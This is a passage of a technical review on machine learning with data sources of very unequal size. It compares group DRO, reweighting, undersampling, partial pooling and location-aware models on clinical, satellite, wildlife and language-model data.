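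Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data while keeping the total fixed. The average error hardly changed over a wide middle range of shares, although the errors of the two groups could change considerably. On the photographs, the average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. On the photographs and the skin lesions, the researchers also tested group DRO and importance sampling, which draws examples from each group in proportion to its share of the population. Both methods helped most when one group was almost absent and less when the shares were already close to optimal. On the other three datasets, the researchers weighted the loss by population share and did not test group DRO. The weighting had little effect on two of these datasets and increased the loss on book reviews.

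A pilot sample can suggest how much to collect from each group, but not very reliably. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then chose shares for a new training set to minimise the higher of the two predicted losses. These shares did better for the worse-off genre than equal or population shares, without increasing the average loss. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%.

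### When discarding data is already close to optimal

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask whether any training method can make up for a lack of examples from a small group. They compare a classifier's error with the lowest possible error on a test set split equally between a large and a small group. Each example has one of two labels and a single input between 0 and 1, and they assume that the probabilities involved change only gradually with the input.

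If the groups are the two classes, then for every training method there is some problem on which the expected excess error is at least:

1 / (600 × n_min^(1/3))

The number of examples in the large group does not appear. Even a method that knew exactly how the large class is distributed would need examples from the small class to work out, for each input, whether the small class is more common there.

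A simple method matches this rate. It subsamples the large class, divides the range of inputs into intervals and predicts the majority label in each one. Its excess error is at most a constant divided by n_min^(1/3), so no method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. Halving the bound requires eight times as many examples from the small class.

The result describes how fast the error falls, not how large it is. With 20 examples, the lower bound is only 0.06 percentage points. Methods could still differ greatly in practice, because the constant factor could be large.

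A second theorem is closer to the case of separate sources. It assumes that the same input has the same probability of each label in both groups, but that some inputs are more common in one group than in the other. The lower bound is now:

1 / (200 × [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]^(1/3))

The overlap τ is the proportion of the two input distributions that coincides. With no overlap, only the small group's examples count. Chatterji and colleagues argue that the overlap needed for the large group to help is unrealistic, but whether it is depends on how unequal the groups are. For clinic C and the two hospitals, the expression in square brackets is 40 with no overlap and 1,036 with an overlap of 10%. At 10%, the theorem no longer rules out a method that does much better than subsampling, though it doesn't show that such a method exists.

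Their experiment supports the theory in a case of unequal classes. They started with 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs and trained networks with two kinds of weighted loss. Adding only dog photographs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points, while adding only cat photographs had little effect and sometimes reduced it. Adding both in the original ratio was less than 2 points better than adding dogs alone. Group DRO showed the same pattern.

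Subsampling's strong benchmark scores are consistent with these theorems, but Idrissi and colleagues suggest other explanations. The benchmark tasks may be so easy that a model can learn them from little data, or the weighting methods may make poor use of the remaining data.

### The worst source may only be unlucky

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% at each of 50 sources, and researchers test it on 20 observations from each. The highest of the 50 observed error rates will be about 27% on average. If they test the source with that highest rate again on 20 new observations, its error rate will average 10%. With 200 observations per source, the highest observed rate would be about 15% on average.

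A source that really is worse can easily go unnoticed. If one source has a true error of 20% and the other 49 have 10%, the worse source has the highest measured error only about 22% of the time, with ties broken at random.

Group DRO responds to the same kind of chance differences in the training losses. Suppose 50 identical sources have 20 observations each, and the model predicts a single number θ for all of them. A source's average squared error is:

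L_g(θ) = s_g² + (ȳ_g − θ)²

Here ȳ_g is the mean of the source's 20 outcomes and s_g² is their variance. If the outcomes are normally distributed with a variance of 1, s_g² has a standard deviation of 0.31 across sources, while the second term averages only 0.05 when θ is the true mean. The source with the highest loss is therefore usually one whose outcomes happened to be widely spread. If its loss exceeds the others by enough, group DRO sets θ to that source's mean, so it estimates θ from 20 observations, whereas ERM would use all 1,000.

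The C/√n_g adjustment does not help here, because it is the same for every source. Minimising regret on the training data removes s_g², which no choice of θ can reduce. The solution is then halfway between the highest and lowest of the 50 means, so it still depends on chance variation in those two sources.

Validation has the same problem. If a model's true error is 10%, an estimate from 20 held-out examples has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20), or 6.7 percentage points, and a 12% chance of showing no errors. If researchers use these examples to choose between a model with a true error of 10% and one with 15%, they will pick the worse model about 32% of the time, assuming the models' mistakes are independent. Reducing the standard error to 2 points at a true error of 10% would take 225 examples.

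### Allowing for uncertainty within each source

One response is to treat a source's training examples as only a rough picture of its patients. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) give each group an uncertainty set, which contains every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the group's training data. This distance is the smallest average amount one would have to move examples to turn one distribution into the other. Training then minimises the highest loss over all groups and all distributions in their sets.

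Searching through every such distribution is impractical for a neural network, so each training step uses an approximation:

1. Change each training example gradually to increase its loss minus γ times the distance moved.
2. Average these penalised losses within each group, and increase the weights of the groups where they are high.
3. Update the model using the changed examples and the new group weights.

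For a linear classifier, moving every input by a fixed distance lowers its score by an amount proportional to the size of the coefficients. The method therefore acts much like regularisation, because it favours models whose predictions do not depend on small details of the training examples.

The method was tested on a census dataset for predicting income, with six groups defined by race and income. Education levels were made equally common in the training data but left unequal in the test data. The method's worst-group accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 56.1% for group DRO and 8.2% for ERM. When the mix of education levels in the test data was varied, the method reached 60% to 63% and group DRO 40% to 45%.

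The smallest group had 501 people, so this is evidence about changes between training and test data, not about very small samples. The method could in principle use larger uncertainty sets for smaller groups, but the algorithm uses a single γ for all groups, so a clinic with 20 patients would get no more allowance for error than a hospital with 9,000. The best γ was 0.0001, so small that the number and size of the steps probably limited the changes more than the distance penalty did.

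The method does not use one source to learn about another, so the sources need not be similar. It assumes that each source's future patients will be similar to its past ones. It can make the model's predictions for clinic C's 20 patients more cautious, but it cannot determine whether a pattern among four of them is real.

### Unlabelled data from the small source

A clinic may have thousands of old X-rays but only 20 with a reliable diagnosis. For such sources, *Semi-supervised Group DRO* (Awasthi, Kale and Pensia, 2024) uses the unlabelled examples together with models from larger sources.

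They begin with an example in which ordinary group DRO fails. Three sources have 20 input features each. The first two have plenty of data but follow exactly opposite linear rules. The third has few labelled examples and follows one of these two rules, but which one is unknown. A single labelled example would usually be enough to identify it. But with fewer than 20, many different rules fit the third source's training data perfectly, so minimising the highest training loss can select a bad one. Leaving the third source out is no better, because the best compromise between opposite rules is to predict zero. If the third source's inputs have a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1 for the others, predicting zero gives it a loss of 100. The best single model has a highest loss of 3.3 across the three sources.

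The proposed method works as follows:

1. Train a separate model on each source.
2. Test the other sources' models on the small source's labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest loss.
3. Use that model to label the small source's unlabelled examples.
4. Minimise the highest regret across sources, using these predicted labels for the small source and real labels for the large ones.

A further rule decides for each source whether its own labels are plentiful enough to use instead.

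The labelled examples are now needed only to choose among trained models, so the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of sources, not with the complexity of the model. Suppose hospital A's model has a true error rate of 10% at clinic C and hospital B's has 30%. If their mistakes are independent, 20 labelled patients are enough to choose the better model about 95% of the time.

The main assumption is that some large source's best model has a loss at the small source at most Δ above the lowest achievable there. The inputs may look quite different, as long as the relation between inputs and labels is similar. With unlimited data from the large sources and unlimited unlabelled data from the small one, the worst loss is at most:

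(lowest possible worst loss) + 2Δ + 2 × (highest irreducible loss of any source)

The last term can be large. Awasthi and colleagues construct a case with Δ = 0 where some model has an error of 25% or less on every source, but any algorithm has at least a 50% chance of choosing a model with an error of 75% or more on some source. Stronger guarantees exist for squared loss.

In a simulation with 100 features, five sources had about 1,000 labelled examples each and ten had only 5. ERM and group DRO both did poorly, while the new method came close to the best possible loss once each small source had about 100 unlabelled examples. However, the researchers had given each small source almost the same rule as one of the large ones. On coloured handwritten digits, the method matched group DRO when labels were plentiful and did better than it when one source had few labels.

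The method would work well at clinic C if its images were mainly just darker. It would do harm if a shadow that meant pneumonia at the clinic were harmless elsewhere. The hospitals' models would label the clinic's X-rays with that shadow as healthy, and training would then reinforce the mistake with thousands of examples.

### Separate data for features and classifier

Last-layer retraining leaves less to learn from the small source because it fits only the final layer. It assumes that features learned mainly from other sources also separate the classes in the small one.

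Nguyen and colleagues found on CelebA that it helps to retrain on examples the network has not already learned. When they set aside 30% of the training data for retraining with group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 89.6% on Waterbirds and 77.9% on MultiNLI, compared with 75.2% and 67.9% without separate data.

Splitting the data can leave too few examples of a very small group for retraining. With 10% of the Waterbirds data used for retraining, which would include about six waterbirds on land, accuracy fell to 83.5% and varied more between runs. Nguyen and colleagues report no result for 5% because they could not sample any examples from the minority groups for retraining. On CivilComments, accuracy was 63.3% with 5% of the data used for retraining, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, and 71.0% with 50%.

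A random 30% of clinic C's patients would be six people. Researchers could instead reserve all 20 for training the last layer, since the clinic has almost no influence on the features under ERM. But this would not help if recognising pneumonia in the clinic's images required features the network had not learned from the hospitals' images.

### Merging similar sources

Combining small sources into larger groups makes their losses less noisy. If the true error rate is 10% in all of the 50 sources with 20 observations each, combining them into ten groups of 100 reduces the standard error of each observed rate from 6.7 points to 3.0. The highest observed rate then averages about 15% instead of 27%.

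*Automated Domain Discovery from Multiple Sources to Improve Zero-Shot Generalization* (2021) forms such groups automatically by pooling the data from all sources and clustering the examples by their features in the network. It uses the clusters as groups for group DRO and repeats the clustering as the features improve. Because some examples inevitably end up in the wrong cluster, the method also balances the weight of each group against the weight of individual examples.

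Merging assumes that examples with similar features need the same treatment, which may be false when a feature means different things in different sources. It can also hide the source with the highest error. If clinic C has an error of 40% and is merged with four clinics of the same size with errors of 10%, the group's error is only 16%. Twenty observations are often too few to check whether the clinic belongs with the others, so the decision has to be based on other knowledge, such as which clinics use the same machine.

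The choice of groups had a large effect in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, but it does not always matter much. In one text-extraction task with a small language model, *STaR-DRO* obtained similar results with broad categories, finer subcategories and combinations of the two.

### Partial pooling

Merging treats sources as either identical or unrelated. Partial pooling is a middle course, in which each group has its own parameters but these come from a common distribution. Models built this way are called hierarchical. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) distinguishes partial pooling from complete pooling, where all the data share the same parameters. With no pooling, each group's parameters are estimated separately.

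In the regression with separate intercepts, partial pooling estimates each source's intercept as a weighted average of its own data and the mean across sources. The weight on the source's own data is:

T / (T + v/n_g)

T is the variance of the true intercepts between sources, and v is the noise variance of a single observation. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted average for trials at several sites.

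Suppose v is 1 and T is 0.05. The weight on a source's own data is 99.8% at hospital A, 98% at hospital B and 50% at clinic C. The expected squared error of the clinic's intercept is 0.05 if the model uses only the clinic's 20 patients or only the mean across sources, and 0.025 if it combines the two. The clinic's patients adjust the clinic's own intercept rather than a shared one, so the correction doesn't make predictions worse at the hospitals. Prediction requires knowing which source each new patient comes from, which group reweighting, JTT and group DRO do not require.

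However, the source label alone is not enough. When Rolf and colleagues added group membership to a model's inputs without partial pooling, losses sometimes rose more steeply for groups with a small share of the data, probably because the model had too few examples to learn the group-specific parts.

The key assumption is exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the data, we have no reason to expect any one source to differ from the rest more than another does. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) notes that results depend on this assumption and on how the model specifies the variation between sources. If clinic C is the only source with an old machine, partial pooling may pull its intercept too far towards the hospitals'. Three sources also provide very little information about T, far less than 50 would.

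According to the same review, a hierarchical model limits how far a huge source can overwhelm a small one, because the weight on the small source's own data cannot fall below a certain level. In the example, that weight stays at 50% even if hospital A adds data from a million more patients, provided that T stays the same.

Evidence for partial pooling from other fields is encouraging but indirect. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) found that partial pooling predicted road crashes much better than complete pooling, but all seven classes of road had plenty of data. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025), which models the behaviour of autistic young people in psychiatric hospitals, reports that separate models overfit patients with few recorded events. Partial pooling made those patients' estimates more stable.

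Partial pooling can also correct the exaggerated error of the worst-looking source. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) tests a similar correction in simulated drug trials, where the aim is to find subgroups that do not benefit. The table compares separate estimates with one form of partial pooling, on a logarithmic scale for the drug's effect:

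| Measure | Separate estimates | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias, worst-looking subgroup | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Typical error, worst-looking subgroup | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Worst subgroup correctly identified | 51% | 63% |
| Average bias, subgroup where the drug does not work | 0.00 | −0.09 |

The last row shows the drawback of partial pooling, which made the drug look slightly effective in the subgroup where it did not work, because the drug worked in the other subgroups.

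Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, apply the idea to measuring a trained model's error in small groups. Their method estimates each group's error partly from groups that share an attribute with it, such as age or sex, and sets the amount of pooling without holding out data. On hospital records and census data, it was more accurate than separate estimates, complete pooling and two earlier methods, with the largest gains in small groups. Adding results from other users of the same model helped further. In an evaluation of an income classifier across 50 US states and territories, adding these results typically halved the error of the estimates and improved them in all but two places. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), which describes one of the two earlier methods, also reports its clearest gains over separate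 estimates in small subgroups.

Khodak and colleagues warn that pooled estimates understate differences between groups, so they recommend reporting confidence intervals too. In the running example, the model's overall error is 5.6%, but it gets 12 of clinic C's 20 patients wrong. If true error rates vary between sources with a standard deviation of 5 points, partial pooling lowers the clinic's estimated error from 60% to about 32%. The lower estimate is sensible if the clinic is an ordinary source whose high error was due to chance, but it seriously understates the problem if the clinic's machine makes the model fail.

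## Tests on regions, biomes and clinical sites

When the groups are real sources, changing the weights has helped much less than on the standard benchmarks. In the broadest test, Crasto and Rolf used four sets of images with known locations to compare ERM, group DRO and models that take the location as an extra input.

### Four sets of images with known locations

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Training images | Smallest group |
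|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images, 62 classes | Continents | 76,863 | Africa, 1,582 (2%) |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area, from satellite images | Urban and rural | 9,778 | Urban, 3,368 (34%) |
| iNat-Biomes | Species in photographs, 8,142 classes | 14 biomes (habitat types such as desert) | 404,627 | Tundra, 762 (0.2%) |
| YFCC | Photographs from the United States, 100 classes | Urban and rural | 66,739 | Rural, 33,360 (50%) |

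Only FMoW and iNat-Biomes have small groups. The two groups in YFCC are almost exactly equal in size, so group reweighting would be practically the same as ERM there. Tundra makes up the same share of its dataset as clinic C does of its own, but it has 762 images instead of 20. Those images can still show at most 762 of the 8,142 species, and giving them more weight cannot teach a model what the other species look like in the tundra.

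The next table gives results for the worst-off group. The measure is accuracy, except for PovertyMap, where it is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth. The numbers in brackets are standard errors over three training runs, or over five splits of the data for PovertyMap. The last column combines the standard errors of the two results, assuming the results vary independently.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Difference | Standard error of difference |
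|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 47.6% (0.9) | 50.0% (1.2) | +2.4 | 1.5 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 (0.03) | 0.41 (0.04) | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| iNat-Biomes | 53.1% (0.5) | 51.5% (0.9) | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| YFCC | 48.1% (0.1) | 48.2% (0.1) | +0.1 | 0.1 |

Group DRO did better on FMoW and worse on iNat-Biomes, and both differences are about 1.6 times their standard error. With three runs per method, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The other two differences are no larger than their standard errors. On FMoW, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 67.1% to 65.0%.

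The standard errors don't include the uncertainty from the limited number of test images. iNat-Biomes has only 69 test images from flooded grasslands, so if that were the worst biome, the difference between the two methods would amount to about one image.

Crasto and Rolf may have put group DRO at a disadvantage by keeping the version of each model with the best average performance on the validation set. Idrissi and colleagues had found that group DRO lost about 15 points of worst-group accuracy when they tuned it that way. The validation and test sets of iNat-Biomes are also identical, so all scores on it are somewhat inflated.

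Group DRO's objective may also not match the PovertyMap test, because group DRO minimises the highest group loss while the test measures the lowest group correlation. Suppose wealth has a variance of 1.0 in urban areas and 0.3 in rural ones, and a model's mean squared error is 0.50 in urban areas and 0.24 in rural ones. If the predictions are well calibrated, the squared correlation is one minus the error divided by the variance, so the correlation is 0.71 in urban areas and 0.45 in rural ones. Group DRO would then shift weight to the urban areas because their loss is higher, even though the model is worse at predicting differences between rural areas.

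### Models that take location as an input

Crasto and Rolf's own models convert latitude and longitude into a list of numbers. They do this with a small network trained from scratch or with GeoCLIP, a network that already links photographs to places. The models then combine these numbers with the features of the image in one of four ways:

- Concatenation puts the two lists side by side and feeds both to the final layer.
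- Geo Priors multiplies the image's score for each class by a score for the class at that location.
- FiLM scales and shifts the image features by amounts that depend on the location.
- D³G trains a separate final layer for each group, then averages their predictions according to how similar the new location is to each group.

During training, each model also predicts the group from the location. The loss for this extra task has a weight of 0.2, and the part of the model that performs it is unused after training. The table shows the best of these models on each dataset.

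| Dataset | Best combination, all with GeoCLIP | Worst group | Change from ERM | Average | Change from ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | D³G | 55.8% (0.7) | +8.2 | 66.6% | −0.5 |
| PovertyMap | FiLM | 0.57 (0.03) | +0.12 | 0.82 | +0.04 |
| iNat-Biomes | Concatenation | 71.1% (0.1) | +18.0 | 73.6% | +14.8 |
| YFCC | Concatenation | 49.2% (0.0) | +1.1 | 52.4% | +1.7 |

These gains are much larger than their standard errors, but choosing the best of several models by their test results exaggerates them. On FMoW, the median of the eight models was about 52%, still slightly above group DRO.

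Location can help because different sources may need different predictions for the same image. Suppose two species look identical. In a large biome 90% of the photographs show species A, while in a small biome with 0.2% of the data 90% show species B. A model that sees only the image has to give the same answer in both:

| Model | Probability given to species A | Accuracy, large biome | Accuracy, small biome | Loss, small biome |
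|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90% in both | 90% | 10% | 2.07 |
| Group reweighting or group DRO | 50% in both | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Model that knows the biome | 90% in the large one, 10% in the small one | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |

Weighting can only decide which biome bears the errors. It cannot supply the missing information, however large the weight or the network.

But the group label alone is often not enough. When Crasto and Rolf replaced the coordinates with the group label, concatenation scored 49.9% on the worst biome, below ERM's 53.1% and about 21 points below concatenation with GeoCLIP. Deserts in Australia and Arizona belong to the same biome but share few species, so the model needs more information than the biome. On FMoW, models given only the continent scored between 50.0% and 51.7%, about the same as group DRO.

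The group labels also contributed little to the training of the location models. Without the extra task of predicting the group, the FMoW model scored 54.0% instead of 55.8%, and the iNat-Biomes model 70.7% instead of 71.1%. The large improvement in average accuracy on iNat-Biomes suggests that location helps with every biome, not only small ones.

All eight models that used location beat ERM on FMoW and PovertyMap, but two did worse than ERM on iNat-Biomes and four did worse on YFCC. FiLM with GeoCLIP was the best model on PovertyMap, but it scored 49.8% on iNat-Biomes and 46.2% on YFCC, compared with ERM's 53.1% and 48.1%. D³G scored as low as 47.0% on iNat-Biomes. Researchers would therefore need reliable validation data from the weaker groups to choose among these models, and a small source can provide little of it.

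Coordinates help most when the data cover many places, because the model can then learn from nearby or similar ones. With only two hospitals and a clinic, coordinates would just label the three sites. More detailed records, such as the type of X-ray machine, could still let the model apply what it learns at larger sites to a smaller one, if some of their machines were similar.

### Last-layer retraining on satellite images

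FMoW also provides a direct comparison of group reweighting and group DRO with continents as the groups. This comparison used ResNet-50, a smaller network than Crasto and Rolf's. After training the whole network by each method, the researchers retrained its last layer on validation images, with equal numbers from every continent:

| Training of the full network | Worst continent before retraining | Worst continent after retraining |
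|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.4% | 41.6% |
| Group reweighting | 31.2% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 30.2% | 40.3% |
| Group DRO with early stopping | 33.1% | 42.5% |

How the network was first trained made little difference, but retraining the last layer added about ten points in every case. Group reweighting may have done poorly partly because it trained for 20 epochs with a standard weight penalty and no tuning. Group weights have little effect under these conditions if the network fits its training data.

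The gain from retraining may come partly from more recent data, as well as from balancing. The validation set contains almost 20,000 additional labelled images, taken after the training images and closer in time to the test images. Balancing also did not leave the small regions with tiny samples, because even Oceania, the smallest, had 693 validation images.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Crasto and Rolf's ERM model, which started from the large pretrained network CLIP, reached 47.6% on the worst continent without any rebalancing. That is 16 points above ResNet-50 with ERM and 5 points above the best retrained version.

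Neither comparison on FMoW included JTT. The original version of JTT also does not specify how to handle numerical outcomes such as PovertyMap's, as Liu, Liu and colleagues note in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025).

### Camera traps and crops

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take a photograph when they detect heat or motion. Koh and colleagues explain that lighting, colour, angle, background, vegetation and the mix of animals vary from camera to camera, so models do poorly at new locations. This problem differs from clinic C's because a new camera has no training images to upweight, not even the few that the clinic has.

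*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) uses such images to test LADDER, a more elaborate form of reweighting that uses a summary of each camera location. LADDER classified 61.7% of test images correctly, compared with 59.2% for a simpler version that shares the weights within each location. The simpler version's standard deviation over five runs was 3.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Another method, ARM-CML, had lower accuracy (54.1%) but a higher F1 score averaged over species, which counts rare species as much as common ones. It scored 14.7% on this measure, compared with at most 12.0% for the simpler version.

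Accuracy at the worst location was of little use for comparing these methods. The paper calls it "nearly degenerate", even among the 35 locations with at least 50 images, so it reports accuracy averaged over those locations instead, which can hide a complete failure at one camera. The average was 50.0% for LADDER, 49.5% for ARM-CML and 48.3% for the simpler version.

None of these studies directly compares group reweighting, JTT and group DRO on camera trap or crop data, although Crasto and Rolf list crop yield estimation among the applications where training data are very unequal across regions.

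### Hospitals as groups

The closest thing to a direct comparison on hospital data comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested all three methods on the X-rays from Boston and Stanford described earlier. These are the accuracies for the worst combination of hospital and diagnosis, with standard deviations over three runs:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 50.1% (0.9) |
| JTT | 57.9% (2.1) |
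| Group DRO, with diagnoses as groups | 59.2% (0.3) |
| Class reweighting | 61.4% (1.3) |
| Balanced sampling of classes | 55.0% (0.2) |

The researchers withheld the hospital labels in this test, so group DRO and the two balancing methods could only use the two diagnoses as groups. The test therefore did not measure the effect of weighting hospitals equally. The published counts imply that the smallest group is the pneumonia patients from Stanford, who make up about a tenth of all pneumonia patients. Balancing the diagnoses raises this group's share of the total weight from 0.2% to about 5%, whereas balancing all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis would have raised it to 25%.

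Class reweighting and balanced sampling have the same objective, yet their scores differ by 6.4 points. The gap between class reweighting and JTT is smaller, at 3.5 points, so the order of the methods may depend on details of training and tuning. Choosing models without hospital labels was also unreliable. Selecting by accuracy on the worse of the two diagnoses, the best criterion on average across the 12 datasets, gave models 6.9 points below the best available on these X-rays, its largest loss on any dataset.

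In a larger study, *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (October 2026) used real hospital systems as the groups for group DRO. They used 7.5 million test results from four US hospital systems to predict, before laboratory results were available, whether an antibiotic would work against a patient's infection. At Mass General Brigham, group DRO had a median AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.720 for ordinary pooled training.

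Mass General Brigham supplied the most data, about 2.2 million results, and even the smallest contributor supplied 1.3 million, so this does not test a small source. Group DRO also had little inequality between sites to correct, because the pooled models' median AUROC was between 0.691 and 0.715 at every site. Performance varied more between antibiotics. Ampicillin was hard to predict because its effect depends mainly on the species of bacteria, which doctors do not yet know when they choose the first treatment and which no weighting of the hospitals could reveal.

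Telling the model which hospital each patient came from changed the median AUROC by less than 0.001. But AUROC measures only whether a model ranks patients correctly, and a site may need different probabilities even when the ranking is right. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues therefore tested a correction for local rates of resistance:

log-odds at the site = model's log-odds − log-odds of the training rate + log-odds of the local rate

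Suppose the model gives a 20% probability of resistance, and resistance occurs in 30% of cases at the site but 15% of the training data. The corrected probability is 38%. The correction assumes that sites differ only in how common resistance is, not in what resistant or susceptible cases look like.

The researchers tested it by training on three hospital systems and applying the model to the fourth. In the five cases where the local rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies fell from 6.1 to 3.7 points, and the gap narrowed in four of the five. However, the researchers used the true rate at the fourth system. A clinic that estimated a rate of 30% from 20 patients would have a standard error of about 10 points, so it would do better to use older records if it had them.

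*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applies group DRO to scans from four centres. Its algorithm lowers the weight of any centre that is absent from a batch, so a small centre could lose weight despite a high loss, as in the earlier example of clinic C. A penalty that pulls the weights closer to equal limits this effect.

### Selective borrowing across ten dementia centres

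Researchers can weight whole models from different sites instead of weighting patients within one shared model. Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, using data on 1,850 people with mild cognitive impairment at ten US research centres, each with 124 to 246 participants. They predicted each person's time to developing dementia from age, sex, education, a cognitive test score and a genetic risk factor.

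The method works in three steps:

1. Fit several types of survival model to the pooled data and to each site separately.
2. Use patients from the target site to find the combination of models that predicts their outcomes best. No model may have a negative weight.
3. Apply this combination to new patients at the target site.

The baseline was a standard ensemble fitted only to pooled data. Both methods use information from other sites, but only the new one can give some sites more weight than others. Like partial pooling, it can also give more weight to the target site's own model as that site's data increase.

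With target-site data, the new method had lower error than the pooled ensemble at six of the ten sites. At Site E, its error fell from 0.147 with no target patients to 0.124 with the largest sample, compared with about 0.141 for the pooled ensemble. At Site I, it fell from 0.196 to 0.184, compared with about 0.197. The two methods did about equally well at three other sites, and the pooled ensemble was better at Site H with every sample size above zero.

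Bayly and colleagues suggest that the method works best when another site is similar to the target, but similarity is at best a partial explanation of their results. They fitted a separate model to each site and measured the average difference between the coefficients of each pair. Site A, which had a close match at a distance of 0.050, improved, and Site F, which was more isolated at 0.135, did not. But Site G gained little despite an even closer match (0.032), and Site B improved despite being the most isolated of these four (0.208).

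The distances are also uncertain because each depends on coefficients estimated from small samples. At Site E, only 29 people developed dementia. The test set contained 30% of the site's participants, or about 37 people, of whom about nine would have developed dementia. Averaging over ten random splits makes the results more stable, but all the splits draw on the same patients.

A simulation with five sites is closer to clinic C's situation. Four sites had 1,500 people each, and two of them resembled the target. With 25 people from the target site and moderate differences between sites, the average squared error of the predicted survival curves was 0.016 for the new method and 0.028 for models fitted to the target site alone. Borrowing from other sites helped less with 150 people from the target site, when the errors were 0.006 and 0.008.

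When no patients from the target site were available, the new method did worse than the pooled ensemble once the sites differed substantially. At the largest difference, its error was 0.103, compared with 0.080 for the pooled ensemble. Without target patients, its weights depended on what worked at the other sites, including those unlike the target. The method could also be unstable when the sites did not differ, because it had to estimate many weights from a few people.

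Bayly and colleagues did not test group reweighting, JTT or group DRO. In the simulation, the 25 target patients made up 0.4% of the data used to fit the pooled models, so upweighting them might have narrowed the gap. But a single reweighted model would still be a compromise between the target and the sites that differed from it, whereas the ensemble could give those sites' models almost no weight.

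## Tests on language and speech models trained on many sources

Language and speech models also learn from sources of very unequal size, which are either languages or text domains such as Wikipedia, computer code and web pages. Large sources often contain more text than training can use, so the model trains on each passage at most once. Training computes the loss on a passage before updating the model on it, so for these sources the training loss measures performance on new text, and the generalisation gap is close to zero. If a small source has a large share of the training, the model goes through the same text many times and can memorise it.

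*TANDEM* (2026) argues that reweighting matters mainly when some domains are short of data. Suppose the aim is to minimise validation loss averaged equally across domains. If each domain's training loss equals its validation loss, training with equal weights minimises exactly this average. Other weights can do better only when the two losses differ.

The argument assumes that training finds the best possible model for the chosen weights. In practice, training stops after a fixed number of steps, and training with other weights may progress faster in that time. The result also applies only to the average loss, not to the loss on the worst domain.

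### When small domains repeat

*TANDEM* tested the argument on SlimPajama, a text collection with seven domains. It measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

The first experiment used a model with 160 million parameters, trained on about 650 million tokens from a sample of 6 billion so that even the smallest domain would not run out of data. Average perplexity was 25.7 with equal weights and 25.4 with the proposed method's weights.

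They then cut the sample to 300 million tokens. A run of 5,000 steps processes about 328 million, so with equal weights each domain supplies 47 million. The model would go through the text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, between five and six times. Meanwhile, it would never see about 60% of the text from C4 and CommonCrawl, the two large web collections. Equal weights now did worse than the domains' natural proportions:

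| Model parameters | Equal weights | Natural proportions | Weights chosen by TANDEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 31.5 | 31.0 | 28.1 |
| 410 million | 29.6 | 27.8 | 25.0 |
| 1 billion | 29.9 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
| 3 billion | 31.0 | – | 23.8 |

With equal weights, the model with 3 billion parameters did worse than the one with 410 million, probably because larger models memorise more. The results for individual domains support this, as perplexity on C4 fell from 71.1 to 60.1 between the smallest and largest models but rose from 34.3 to 41.8 on Wikipedia.

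TANDEM chooses the weights with a small model, as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy for a few steps on the training data, and the other on the training data plus some held-out data.
3. Compare the copies' training losses in each domain, and raise the weight of domains where the held-out data helped most.
4. Continue training the first copy, then repeat the comparison.

The final model trains on data sampled with the resulting weights. In the 300-million-token test, the five small domains made up 17% of the data. Equal weights would raise their share to 71%, while TANDEM chose 44%. In the 160-million-parameter model, four of the five had lower perplexity than under equal weights, although all five had less weight. StackExchange's perplexity rose from 17.9 to 18.2. Some of the improvement may come from the extra web text, since training on one domain can help another.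 Holstege and colleagues had also found that in regression, weaker training weights can be best even if every group counts equally in the final average.

The size of a domain matters as well as the number of times it is repeated. When the researchers trained the smallest model on the full 6 billion tokens, equal weights would again have repeated StackExchange about five times, but TANDEM lowered perplexity only from 17.1 to 16.3. StackExchange was now 20 times as large, and so harder for a small model to memorise.

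Lower perplexity also did not make the model noticeably more useful. In the 300-million-token test, the model with 160 million parameters averaged 32.9% on seven standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with either set of weights. The method helped slightly more when the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on six categories of language task, each with between 13,195 and 89,572 examples. It raised average accuracy from 82.5% with equal weights to 83.3%.

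### Sampling languages more evenly

Developers of multilingual models often use temperature sampling, which lies between natural proportions and equal weights. Even a moderate temperature can repeat a small language many times. Suppose one language has 100 billion words, another has 10 million, and training uses 100 billion words in total:

| Temperature | Small language's share | Times its text repeats |
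|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1.21 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 1.43 | 0.16% | 16 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3.33 | 5.9% | 592 |
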